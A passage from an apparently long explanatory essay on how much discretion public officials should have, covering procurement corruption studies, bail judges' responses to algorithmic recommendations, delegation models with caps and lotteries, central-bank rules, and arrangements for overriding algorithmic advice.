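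Hungary introduced such a threshold in 2011, at 25 million forints, or about $90,000. In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014, excluding construction. Agencies awarded about 3.5 per cent of contracts by invitation before the reform and more than half afterwards.

An agency estimates a contract's value before it chooses the procedure. After the reform, a large spike of contracts appeared just below 25 million forints, with a gap just above, evidently because buyers chose their estimates to avoid the auction. The pattern persists when Szucs adds up each agency's yearly purchases from the same firm, so few buyers seem to have split large projects into small ones. Most were apparently willing to buy less so they could choose the supplier.

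A buyer could estimate 24.9 million either to avoid paperwork or to help a friend, so the spike alone does not prove favouritism. To separate these motives, Szucs looks at which firms took part. Research assistants had checked the 500 largest suppliers for links to political parties by comparing the names of managers, owners and board members with lists of candidates and searching the news. The spike was larger for contracts that attracted at least one firm connected to the governing party. Szucs estimates that when such a firm was present, buyers would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to gain discretion.

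At the threshold, contracts awarded by invitation cost 9 per cent more, relative to the buyer's own estimate, than auctioned ones, and the winning firms were 32 per cent less productive. Where at least one connected firm took part, a connected firm was 28 percentage points more likely to win. Discretion alone does not explain the size of these gaps, because the buyers that moved below the threshold differed from the others. Szucs corrected for this by comparing auctions before and after the reform at different contract values. Many buyers near the threshold had switched to the invitation procedure, but few far above it had, so Szucs could use the change in the remaining auctions to infer what sort of buyer had left.

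After this correction, discretion raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 10 to 12 per cent. So roughly two thirds of the productivity gap came from which buyers chose discretion. The buyers keenest on discretion tended to end up with weak suppliers even in an auction. Szucs considers this consistent with corruption, and it does not fit the hope that the most competent buyers would use discretion most.

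In 2011 Italy began letting public buyers negotiate with firms of their choice on works contracts worth less than €1 million, up from €500,000. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) found that politically connected firms then won a larger share of municipal contracts, and that the winners had been less productive before they won.

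### Results more favourable to discretion

Other Italian research found little harm. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018), Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared public works on either side of an earlier threshold. Where buyers could choose whom to invite, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. In a VoxEU column, they report no effect on the number of bidders, winners' discounts, or most measures of how the work went. They excluded roadworks, where contracts bunched at the threshold as they did in Hungary.

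A firm may keep winning because it is the buyer's friend or because it did good work last time. The unchanged discounts fit good work better, though a buyer could also favour a friend at the going price. Across 33 European countries, Hoekman and Tas (2024), in *Discretion and public procurement outcomes in Europe*, found higher contract prices where rules restricted discretion more. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison at a threshold.

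*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the disagreement, using data on Italian firms and officials investigated for corruption. Negotiated contracts were linked to corruption only when the buyer had also restricted competition, for instance by dealing with fewer firms than the law required. An earlier draft reported that a large rise in negotiated contracts during the 2000s had led to only a minimal increase in the share going to investigated firms. Data on investigations miss anyone who was never caught, and a corrupt official who invites enough firms to look respectable is probably harder to catch.

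The Hungarian figures fit this explanation. The law required buyers to invite at least three firms, but on average only 2.25 took part. A minimum number of invitations gives little protection if the buyer can invite firms that will not compete.

Decarolis and colleagues also found that corrupt officials preferred negotiated contracts, but that administrations with an official under investigation used them less than other administrations did. They suggest this is because monitors restrict discretion where they suspect corruption. A simple comparison of offices could therefore make discretion look less prone to corruption than it is, because monitors leave it to the offices they trust.

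Whether officials are appointed or elected may matter too. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues looked for Italian administrations that adjusted contract values to stay below the thresholds. They found substantial manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials, but none in those led by elected ones. This may be because voters discipline elected officials, or because elected officials have other ways of helping their friends.

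Discretion can also serve the purpose it was granted for. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental inspections of factories in India. Inspections the regulator targeted at its discretion were better at finding serious polluters than extra inspections assigned at random. If inspectors had mostly used their freedom to protect friends or collect easy bribes from clean factories, we would expect the opposite. Random choice is a low standard, although most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges seem not to have met it. The comparison also cannot rule out favours to a few dirty factories, since targeting could still be good overall.

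### Judges before an election

The prospect of re-election can bend an official's decisions even if the official takes no bribes or favours. Where judges run in partisan elections, a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may have to answer for it during the campaign. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards.

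Defendants do not become more dangerous because an election is near, so the timing is evidence of pressure, much as the presence of a connected bidder was in Hungary. The judges followed the algorithm more often as elections approached, which on its own would have looked like growing discipline, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

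Before the election, the judges seem to have set aside doubts about the model that they acted on at other times of the year. This also differs from the usual pretext, in which an official invents doubts. Some of the judges' doubts were probably poor ones, given how badly most bail judges do when they override, but nothing the judges had learned led them to drop those doubts.

### Kentucky's recommendation

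A change in Kentucky's law shows that a recommendation can alter decisions even when it gives the official no new information. After an arrest there, a court employee phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A checklist scores each defendant from 0 to 24. The judge hears whether the risk is low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not the score itself.

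In June 2011 the state, still using the same checklist, began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90 per cent of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

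Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Some of this rise could still have come from information, because the law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which some had perhaps not been doing. To remove that part, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-offs. At 14 points, the gap in lenient bail between moderate and high risk was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards, an increase of 6.2. At 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same, the gap was 7.9 points before and 9.9 afterwards. If judges responded to the label equally strongly in both periods, they had been using it in 7.9/9.9, or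 about 80 per cent, of cases before the law. The effect of the recommendation itself is then

6.2 − 0.20 × *L*,

where *L* is the effect of the label at the higher cut-off. Since *L* must lie between 0 and 8.1 points, the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

Another check covers defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk points. The judge could hear at once that they were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent.

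Albright's explanation is that the law made a lenient mistake less risky for the judge. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed's magazine, Albright says that some of the blame "may go to the legislature" when a judge follows its recommendation. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. Whichever explanation is right, whoever sets the cut-off influences decisions that formally belong to the judge.

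Recommendations can also push officials in the harsher direction. Albright cites work by David Hausman on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the recommendations. Albright also cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when arithmetical mistakes made sentencing guideline recommendations too high or too low, the sentences judges gave changed too. These judges failed to correct some plain errors, whereas child-protection staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low.

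### When a recommendation becomes the yardstick for blame

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their official wants what the public body wants, except that she suffers an extra personal loss when she goes against the recommendation and is wrong. She suffers no extra loss when she makes a mistake by following the recommendation, or when an override turns out well.

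In the evacuation example, the break-even chance of 10 per cent is *b*/(*a* + *b*), with a missed flood costing *a* = 90 and a needless evacuation *b* = 10. Now suppose the model recommends staying, and a needless evacuation ordered against its advice costs her an extra *D* in blame. She will evacuate only when the chance exceeds

(*b* + *D*)/(*a* + *b* + *D*).

With *D* = 5, this comes to 15/105, or about 14 per cent. The official who saw water seeping through the levee put the chance at 13 per cent, so a modest fear of blame is enough to keep her quiet and leave people at home.

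A recommendation to evacuate causes the opposite mistake. If the official would face an extra loss of 100 for a flood after she kept people at home, she will keep them there only when she puts the chance of a flood below 10/200, or 5 per cent. When she puts it between 5 and 10 per cent, she will evacuate the town to protect herself.

Blame could come from audits, lawsuits or the press. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is easier if the doctor followed the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from psychology alone. If people compare a result with what they would have got by following the recommendation, and feel losses more strongly than gains, they will follow it too often even when nobody reviews their decisions.

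The more officials fear blame for departing from a recommendation, the more often they follow it and the worse the public body does. In some settings a recommendation is worse than none. For example, an official may judge a river better than the model does but fear blame so much that she departs from the model's recommendation only when she is certain. She would use her own judgement if she had no recommendation, but she almost always copies the model when it gives her one.

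McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that the designer give recommendations less often if officials are afraid to override them. The designer could also let the algorithm return "don't know" in doubtful cases, or withhold scores near the cut-off. Withholding a score can improve the decisions of an official who fears blame, because she no longer has a recommendation to hide behind or defy, but it could only worsen the decisions of an official without that fear. It works only if nobody treats the missing score as a recommendation.

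The mid-Atlantic judges overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. We would expect the opposite from judges who feared blame, because a needless detention often goes unnoticed while a release that ends in a crime can make the news. Fear of blame evidently did not govern their ordinary decisions, but it may have mattered more near an election, when Angelova and colleagues saw judges move towards detention.

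Researchers can rarely count the cases in which an official keeps a doubt to herself, because logs don't record them. An office may have few overrides because its model is excellent or because its staff are afraid to override it. An official may also stay silent on purpose. If her superior wants no disruption in election week and the model recommends staying, she can ignore the seepage without having to invent a reason.

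Punishing overrides that turn out badly, in order to stop pretexts, can make this worse. The honest official from the start of this section evacuates when the chance of a flood is 25 per cent, which saves the town an expected loss of 15. Three in four of her evacuations end in a dry night. If each of those brings her 21 in blame, her expected penalty is 0.75 × 21 = 15.75. That is more than the 15 she saves the town, so she will stop overriding even if she feels the town's losses as her own. The biased official's evacuations end in a dry night 95 per cent of the time, so his expected penalty is 19.95. If he gains 25 from each evacuation, he will carry on. The agency then gets too many overrides from him and too few from her, and its log contains only his.

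## How much discretion to allow

An agency can decide beforehand how far its officials may depart from a recommendation, instead of punishing overrides afterwards. Economists call this the *delegation problem*. They usually study it for decisions about how much to do something, such as how far a dam operator should lower the river before a storm, because the faults of rules and of officials can then be measured on the same scale.

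### Rule or discretion?

Suppose that lowering the river too far is as harmful as not lowering it far enough, and that the harm grows with the square of the error. A rule sets the drop using the forecast and what riverside businesses report about their premises. Because the rule leaves out what only the operator knows, it causes an average harm of *V*, the variance of her private information. Businesses that exaggerate in their reports add a further harm, *G*.

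An operator with discretion uses what she knows. But she lowers the river by *b* too much, because people in the town would blame her for a flood and few would notice a drained wetland. Her judgement also varies from day to day for no good reason, and this noise has a variance of *N*. Discretion has the lower expected loss when

*V* + *G* > *b*² + *N*.

In *Rules versus Discretion* (2017), Kocherlakota, who sat on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee until 2015, derives the core of this inequality, *V* > *b*², for a central bank. Surprises that neither the rule nor the official can foresee add the same amount to both sides, so they cancel.

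Suppose the operator's private information typically shifts the right drop by 10 centimetres, so *V* is 10², or 100, and gaming adds 20. The loss under the rule is then 120. If her bias is 12 centimetres and her noise is 6, the loss under discretion is 12² + 6², or 180, so the agency should impose the rule.

Suppose the agency gives a weight of 25 per cent to a second model, in which silt has changed how the river responds to the dam. Under that model, the variance of what the rule leaves out is 500 instead of 100, so giving it this weight raises the rule's expected loss by 100. How much the loss from discretion changes depends on how much of the silt's effect the operator can see.

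| Situation | Loss from the rule | Loss from discretion |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the agency's model | 120 | 180 |
| Doubt, and the operator sees the whole change | 220 | 180 |
| Doubt, and she sees half of it | 220 | 230 |
| Doubt, and she sees none of it | 220 | 280 |

If the official can see the whole change, a weight of more than 15 per cent on the second model is enough to favour discretion, but no weight is enough if she can't see any of it. An agency that argues for discretion because its model may be wrong therefore also has to show that its officials would notice the error.

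The comparison also assumes that the agency uses the best possible rule. Kocherlakota stresses that only this rule and others close to it can outperform a biased official who has little private information. If the agency's rule lowers the river by 8 centimetres too little on average, its loss rises by 64, from 120 to 184, and discretion gives the lower loss even without a second model.

The noise term depends on whether the official knows how noisy her own judgement is. If her noise has a variance of 150 and she relies entirely on her own estimate, she does worse than a rule that loses 100, even with no bias. The best weight for judgement this noisy is two fifths, and if she moves only that far from the rule towards her own estimate, her loss falls to 60. An unbiased official who weighs her own judgement correctly never does worse than a rule that ignores it. The bail judges' results suggest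 that many officials give their own judgement too much weight.

### A cap on what the official may choose

The agency can't allow discretion and then subtract the operator's bias, because she would adjust her requests. If she always asked to lower the river by 12 centimetres too much and a superior took 12 off each request, she would soon notice and ask for 24 too much. Paying her according to results could align her aims with the agency's, but public bodies can seldom do this, so most of this research rules payments out. The agency can then only choose which actions to permit.

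In work around 1980, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that in a standard case the best set of permitted actions is an interval. Suppose that the right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that only the official sees it, and that she always wants *b* more. Since she never wants too little, the interval needs only a cap, *c*. Whenever the right action is below *c* − *b*, she gets what she wants and misses by *b*. In the other cases she chooses the cap. The expected loss is

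*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first term covers the cases in which she chooses freely, and the second covers those in which the cap binds. Setting the derivative with respect to *c* to zero gives *b*² = (1 − *c*)², so the best cap is 1 − *b*. Substituting this into the formula gives a loss of

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

A fixed rule would always set the action at 0.5, with a loss of 1/12, the variance of the right action. Under full discretion, which lets the official go above 1, the loss is *b*².

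| Official's bias *b* | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, an agency choosing between full discretion and a fixed rule would choose the fixed rule. A cap at 0.7 cuts the loss under that rule by a third. In the 40 per cent of cases where the right action is below 0.4, the official chooses freely and the loss is 0.09. In the other 60 per cent she chooses 0.7, the average of the right actions in those cases. The cap then works like a fixed rule that has to cover only the range from 0.4 to 1, so the loss is 0.03 instead of 0.083. The official's information is valuable even when the cap binds, because it rules out the low cases.

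As the bias grows, the cap has to come down and binds more often. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is 0.5 and binds in every case. This is the same as the fixed rule, so the agency should allow no discretion.

### When a cap is the wrong limit

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which an agency does best to let an official choose any action within an interval, and shows that these conditions hold when the official's preferences are close enough to the agency's. But Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that the agency may do better to permit only two actions if the official's bias changes enough from case to case.

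For example, suppose an official always hedges. The right action again lies between 0 and 1, but she moves only a fifth as far from the middle as she should, so her choices all fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss under full discretion is then 0.053. If the agency permits only 0.25 and 0.75, she picks whichever is closer to what she wants, which is 0.25 when the right action is in the lower half and 0.75 when it is in the upper half. The loss falls to 0.021 because she can no longer choose the compromises she prefers, so the agency gets more use out of what she knows.

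A gap in the permitted range of actions can also encourage an official to gather information. Ball and Gao (2024) study an official who has to do this before deciding. If she can always pick a middle action, she loses little by staying uninformed. Once the agency removes that action, she has more reason to inspect the levee.

How much discretion to allow also depends on the spread of cases. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) gives an example in which the right action is 0.4 in half of the cases and 0.9 in the rest, and the official always wants 0.1 more than the right action. If the agency permits only those two actions, the official chooses the right one every time. If it instead sets a cap high enough to permit 0.9, the official can also choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right.

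### Officials who share the public's aims

So far the bias has come from something the official wants for herself. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that discretion can produce bad results even when officials want exactly what the public wants, because people act on what they expect officials to do later.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of building on a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain 2 from living by the river but, without a levee, would each expect to lose 5 to floods. A levee protecting all of them costs 300. If the government could commit never to build one, nobody would move there. But once the houses exist, the levee would prevent losses of 500, so a sensible official will build it. The families foresee this and move in, gaining 200 in total while the public pays 300. The official's decision is right at the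 time, but everyone together is 100 worse off than if the government had been unable to build the levee. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

Kydland and Prescott's main application was monetary policy. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, combine their argument with private information. In their benchmark model,

unemployment = *U* + expected inflation − actual inflation,

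where *U* is the natural rate of unemployment. The central bank wants low unemployment, and it wants inflation close to a level *h* that changes with conditions only the bank can see. Leaving out a constant factor, its loss is the square of unemployment plus the square of the gap between inflation and *h*. If workers and firms expect inflation of *x*, the bank's best choice is

(*U* + *x* + *h*)/2.

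Suppose *h* averages zero. If people expected zero inflation, the bank would choose *U*/2 on average to reduce unemployment. People learn to expect this and raise their wages accordingly, which leads the bank to choose still more inflation. Expectations settle only when *x* equals *U*. Inflation then averages *U*, but unemployment also averages *U*, the same as it would have been with no inflation, so the bank's attempt to reduce unemployment only biases inflation upward.

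Fixing inflation at zero would remove this bias but would prevent the bank from using what it knows about *h*. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe show that under fairly general conditions the best arrangement is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The table shows this result for their benchmark model when *h* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Natural unemployment *U* | Highest inflation allowed | Cases in which the bank chooses freely |
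|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cap needed | All |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 1 or more | 0 | None |

The units are arbitrary, and *U* measures how strongly the bank is tempted to surprise people. The best degree of discretion falls to zero as this temptation grows relative to the importance of what the bank knows.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe find that the best cap does not depend on the bank's record. Lowering the cap for a bank that had often chosen the maximum would punish it by making future policy worse, which harms the public as much as the bank. In their model, this harm exceeds the benefit. The result can change if the public later gets a fairly precise signal of what the bank knew. A flood agency often gets such a signal when it checks the gauges the next morning, so it has more reason than their model suggests to let an official's limits depend on her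 record.

### Choosing the person instead of the limit

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker keeps the discretion to respond to economic conditions, but people expect less inflation because of who holds it.

In the model above with *U* = 0.5, full discretion for a banker who shares the public's preferences has an expected loss of 0.667, compared with 0.583 for a fixed inflation rate and 0.515 for the best cap. With full discretion, a banker who gives about three times the normal weight to missing the inflation goal reduces the loss to 0.486. But she lets unemployment swing more than the public would like, so the best appointment is somebody moderately averse to inflation rather than extremely so.

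The appointment works better than the cap here because the banker can still respond to extreme cases in which a cap would stop her. But this depends on the government recognising her preferences beforehand and on those preferences lasting. A flood agency whose officials evacuate too readily because they fear blame could similarly appoint somebody known to dislike needless evacuations. If the agency misjudged her, nothing would limit the damage, whereas a cap binds whoever holds the post.

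Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, writes in a comment published with Kocherlakota's paper that governments already typically appoint such "conservative central bankers". He also thinks the oath of office probably binds them more strongly than the devices in academic models. If he is right, the bias that rules are supposed to correct may already be small. Blinder adds that time inconsistency predicts inflation that is too high, whereas the puzzle of 1965 to 1980 was why inflation kept rising. He also writes that Paul Volcker used discretion to bring inflation down in the early 1980s.

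### Information that no rule can contain

Most academic economists concluded from Kydland and Prescott that central banks should follow rules. Kocherlakota objects that a central bank has information that nobody can write into a rule. In August 2007, for instance, the French bank BNP Paribas suddenly closed three investment funds. The right response depended on many details, and a rule-maker would have had to foresee the event and specify how much each detail mattered. Kocherlakota calls such information "nonrulable" because no formula written in advance could use it, even if outsiders have it too.

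Kocherlakota then estimates the committee's upward bias, which is the other side of the inequality. From 1997 to about 2016, the Fed's staff never forecast inflation as high as 2.25 per cent for the following one to two years. The target was 2 per cent, so this puts the bias at no more than 0.25 percentage points. Discretion is therefore better if nonrulable information typically shifts the right policy by more than a quarter of a point of inflation, which seems likely in a crisis and less obvious in quiet years.

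This argument leaves out noise. In the Romers' data, which mostly cover earlier years, the committee's squared error in forecasting inflation was 0.18 higher than its staff's, about three times the square of Kocherlakota's bias. Blinder makes the same point more generally, saying that the real choice is between somewhat incorrect rules and imperfect discretion, and that mathematics cannot settle it. But the Romers' figures do not support a fixed rule either, because the staff also adjust their forecasts by judgement. The figures are more relevant to who should exercise discretion than to whether anyone should.

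Kocherlakota's historical example is the slow recovery after the recession of 2007–09. The Fed's staff assumed in their forecasts that the committee would return to the *Taylor rule*, a formula that sets the interest rate based on inflation and the strength of the economy. In late 2010, the committee's median member thought that the best policy would still leave unemployment at 7.1 per cent three years later, well above the long-run rate of 5.3 per cent. The staff also forecast 7.1 per cent. Kocherlakota concludes that members had come to treat a forecast based on the Taylor rule as their goal, although they were free to do more.

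Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, agrees that policy could have been looser but doubts that the Taylor rule was the reason it was not. In his comment on the paper, he reports no mention of the rule in the transcript of the November 2009 meeting and brief references on only 5 of 238 pages a year later. He suspects that opposition in Congress and disagreement on the committee mattered more. The lack of references does not refute Kocherlakota, since members can absorb a rule through their staff's forecasts without naming it, but it leaves his explanation resting mainly on the similarity between two sets of figures.

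Svensson would also rather commit a central bank to its targets and let it decide how to reach them than choose between rules and discretion. Mishkin (2017), in *Making Discretion in Monetary Policy More Rule-Like*, likewise thinks economists have posed the debate badly. A clear target can reduce an official's bias without wasting her private information, if somebody can check whether she met it. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures regularly, so anyone can check a central bank against its target. An emergency official told to "evacuate when the risk justifies it" also has a target, but her superiors cannot observe the risk afterwards.

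### When the agency does not know the odds

To set the cap in the earlier example, an agency must know how often each kind of case occurs and how biased the official is. An agency in doubt about its model may not know these things. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.3 and sets the cap at 0.7. If the bias is really 0.1, the cap loses 0.015, more than the 0.010 from full discretion. If the bias is really 0.5, the cap loses 0.101, more than the 0.083 from the fixed rule. In both cases either full discretion or the fixed rule would be better than the cap, but the agency can't tell which.

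Cases that the agency thought impossible are more dangerous. Suppose the right action is occasionally 1.5, perhaps because a barge has broken loose. An official with a bias of 0.3 and full discretion still misses by 0.3, but an official capped at 0.7 misses by 0.8 and loses 0.64. If such cases make up more than about 6 per cent of the total, full discretion does better than the cap. Doubt about the range of possible cases is therefore a reason for a looser cap, or one that the official can break in an emergency.

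Kocherlakota offers a version of the inequality for a public body that cannot put probabilities on the official's information and so considers the worst case. Discretion is then better than any rule if that information could ever shift the right action by more than the official's bias. The dam operator would get full discretion if she might conceivably know something that shifts the right action by more than 12 centimetres. This test is very easy to pass, partly because it uses the worst case for what the rule might miss but treats the bias as known. An agency just as unsure about its officials' bias would have to compare the largest possible surprise with the largest possible bias.

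*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the official who wants *b* more, but here the public body has no idea how often each case occurs and wants to keep its expected loss low in the worst case. The cap then loses its advantage. With a bias of 0.3, a cap at 0.7 has a worst-case loss of 0.09, the same as full discretion, because the official still gets everything she wants in low cases. The paper proves that no fixed set of permitted actions has a lower worst-case loss than the better of two extremes, full discretion or a single fixed action.

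The public body can reduce its worst-case loss by leaving part of the decision to chance. When the bias is 0.5, the best fixed limit has a worst-case loss of 0.25. If the body instead fixes the action at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the official choose anything from 0.5 to 1, the worst expected loss falls to 0.19. This works because the fixed action does well in low cases and the range does well in high ones, so their losses partly offset each other. The best rule of this kind lowers the loss to 0.17. At a bias of 0.3, the improvement is much smaller, with the loss falling from 0.09 to 0.081.

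That best rule always permits one low default action and forbids the actions just above it. Beyond this gap, the official may usually choose within a range whose limits are set by a lottery. The gap stops her from going slightly above the default in every low case, and she crosses it only when the case justifies a large departure. He and colleagues also show that the same rule stays best when the public body knows only an upper limit on the official's bias.

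The best arrangement changes again if the public body knows the average case but nothing else about the distribution, as Jia assumes in *Random Cap*. If the bias is smaller than that average, the best arrangement is a cap drawn at random, with no gap, which does better than every fixed cap.

Few agencies could tell a river town that a lottery had decided how much discretion the official had that night. The default and the gap are easier to defend, because under them officials follow the recommendation unless they are prepared to depart from it substantially. But the rule is proven optimal only with the lottery. Without it, the gap does no better in the worst case than the better of the two extremes.

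Both papers assume that the official knows the right action exactly and that only the public body is unsure. The river official is unsure too. She has to judge from two models and some water seeping through a levee, and in the worst case she judges wrongly. Because both papers leave out this possibility, they probably make discretion look safer than it is.

### Dividing authority between an official and an algorithm

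Discretion also affects how hard an official works to learn about the options. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare giving the final decision to an official or to an algorithm. In their model, there are several projects, some of them disastrous, and at first nobody knows which is which. The algorithm's reliability is the probability that it identifies the public body's favourite project; otherwise it reports nothing. The official can also identify the projects, but only by making an effort. Whichever of the two lacks the final decision can still advise, and if neither learns anything, the safe choice is to do nothing.

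Suppose the public body gets a payoff of 1 from its preferred option and 0.8 from the official's. The official gets 1 from her preferred option and 0.5 from the public body's. Her effort equals her chance of learning the truth, and it reduces her payoff by half its square.

| Algorithm's reliability | Who decides | Official's effort | Public body's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Official | 75% | 0.725 |
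| 50% | Algorithm | 50% | 0.700 |
| 75% | Official | 63% | 0.781 |
| 75% | Algorithm | 25% | 0.800 |

When the algorithm decides, the official's work matters only if the algorithm finds nothing, so she does less of it. Athey, Bryan and Gans describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In this example the public body should let the official decide until the algorithm's reliability reaches two thirds, even though only she is biased.

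The official also works less hard as the algorithm improves, whoever decides. With no algorithm, the official in this example would learn the truth every time and the public body would gain 0.8. Letting an algorithm that is right three quarters of the time make the decisions therefore adds nothing. The example is exaggerated, because few officials could learn everything however hard they worked, but it shows how a public body can buy a better algorithm and get no better decisions.

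In the model, an employer may even gain from a deliberately biased algorithm, because an official who dislikes its choices will work harder to avoid them. A public body could hardly defend using such an algorithm to the people who received the bad recommendations. The effect on officials' effort is more plausible, though the paper has no data on it. It is consistent with the behavior of tax inspectors in Senegal, who were less likely to carry out an audit if an algorithm had selected it.

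This algorithm either finds the best project or reports nothing, so the official can always tell when it has failed. A misspecified model makes a recommendation every time, even when it is wrong. Suppose the algorithm is again right 75 per cent of the time, but in the other cases it recommends, without warning, a project that gives the public body and the official a loss of 1 each. If the algorithm decides, the official has no reason to make any effort, and the public body's expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If she decides and follows the algorithm only when she has learned nothing herself, she raises her effort to 88 per cent and the public body's expected gain is 0.76. The official should therefore now have the final decision, even though the algorithm is right as often as before.

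## Arrangements for overriding a recommendation

If the official keeps the final decision, the agency must still decide what she has to do before overriding a recommendation. The usual arrangements all let her use some of her private information while making some kind of abuse harder. Researchers have tested few of them on real officials.

### Written reasons

The mildest arrangement lets the official override any recommendation as long as she writes down why. This discourages careless overrides and gives the agency a record to compare with what happened. But Kentucky's judges could satisfy such a rule with a phrase like "flight risk", and a biased official can write "the model is unreliable tonight" as easily as an honest one. The agency learns more if the reason has to include a fact that somebody else can check, such as where and when she saw water coming through the levee. An official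 who wanted to invent a pretext would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than giving a vague opinion.

Having to write reasons also makes overriding a recommendation more work than following it. Like fear of blame, the extra work can keep an official from voicing a modest doubt. An agency can reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the official followed the model.

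Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. There is better evidence for having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Experiments that Green cites found that this can improve the final decision. The record also shows the agency what the official thought before the model influenced her.

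### A second reviewer

An official who needs a colleague's consent to override a recommendation can't do a friend a favour on her own. Whether this requirement improves decisions depends on how good her overrides were without it.

When the levee really is weak, the chance of a flood is 25 per cent and an evacuation reduces the expected loss by 15. On an ordinary night, the chance is 5 per cent and an evacuation increases the expected loss by 5. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the evacuations recommended when the levee is weak and 30 per cent of those recommended on ordinary nights.

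| Well-founded proposals out of 20 | Expected saving without a reviewer | Expected saving with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 120 |
| 14 | 180 | 180 |
| 18 | 260 | 240 |

The reviewer does more harm than good once more than 70 per cent of the proposals are well founded, because blocking a sound evacuation is three times as harmful as allowing a needless one. Even a fairly perceptive reviewer can therefore make a good official's decisions worse. A reviewer who relies on the same information as the official, or who approves every proposal, only adds delay.

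Which overrides need approval also matters. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's consent only to leave a flagged report uninvestigated, which may be one reason they dismissed too few false alarms.

### Bands and quotas

A permitted band lets the official move a certain distance from the recommendation. Like the caps that economists study, it limits the size of any favour the official can do. It suits a model that is usually a little wrong, but is nearly useless when the model is badly wrong, as Robodebt was. The student in the earlier example seemed to owe A$3,250 but owed nothing. An officer who could adjust debts by up to 10 per cent would still have had to demand at least A$2,925.

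A quota limits the number of overrides instead. This gives an official a reason to save them for the cases where she is surest, and it limits the damage a biased official can do. The case for quotas is mainly theoretical, and it depends on the agency handling many cases. Suppose the model fails on one night in ten, independently of other nights. Over 200 nights, a quota of 25 overrides will be too small only about one time in ten. An official who faces ten nights a year and has one override will need more than one in 26 per cent of years. In another 35 per cent she will need none, and could use hers to override a sound recommendation.

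Some regulators have come close to setting a minimum rate of overrides. According to Green, European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An official who overrides a few more recommendations to look independent will choose them almost at random, which makes decisions worse if the algorithm is fairly accurate.

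### Escape clauses

An escape clause suspends the recommendation when an event named in the clause happens. It lets the official act on particular facts that the agency knows the model leaves out, but it gives her no general authority to use vague doubt about the model as a pretext.

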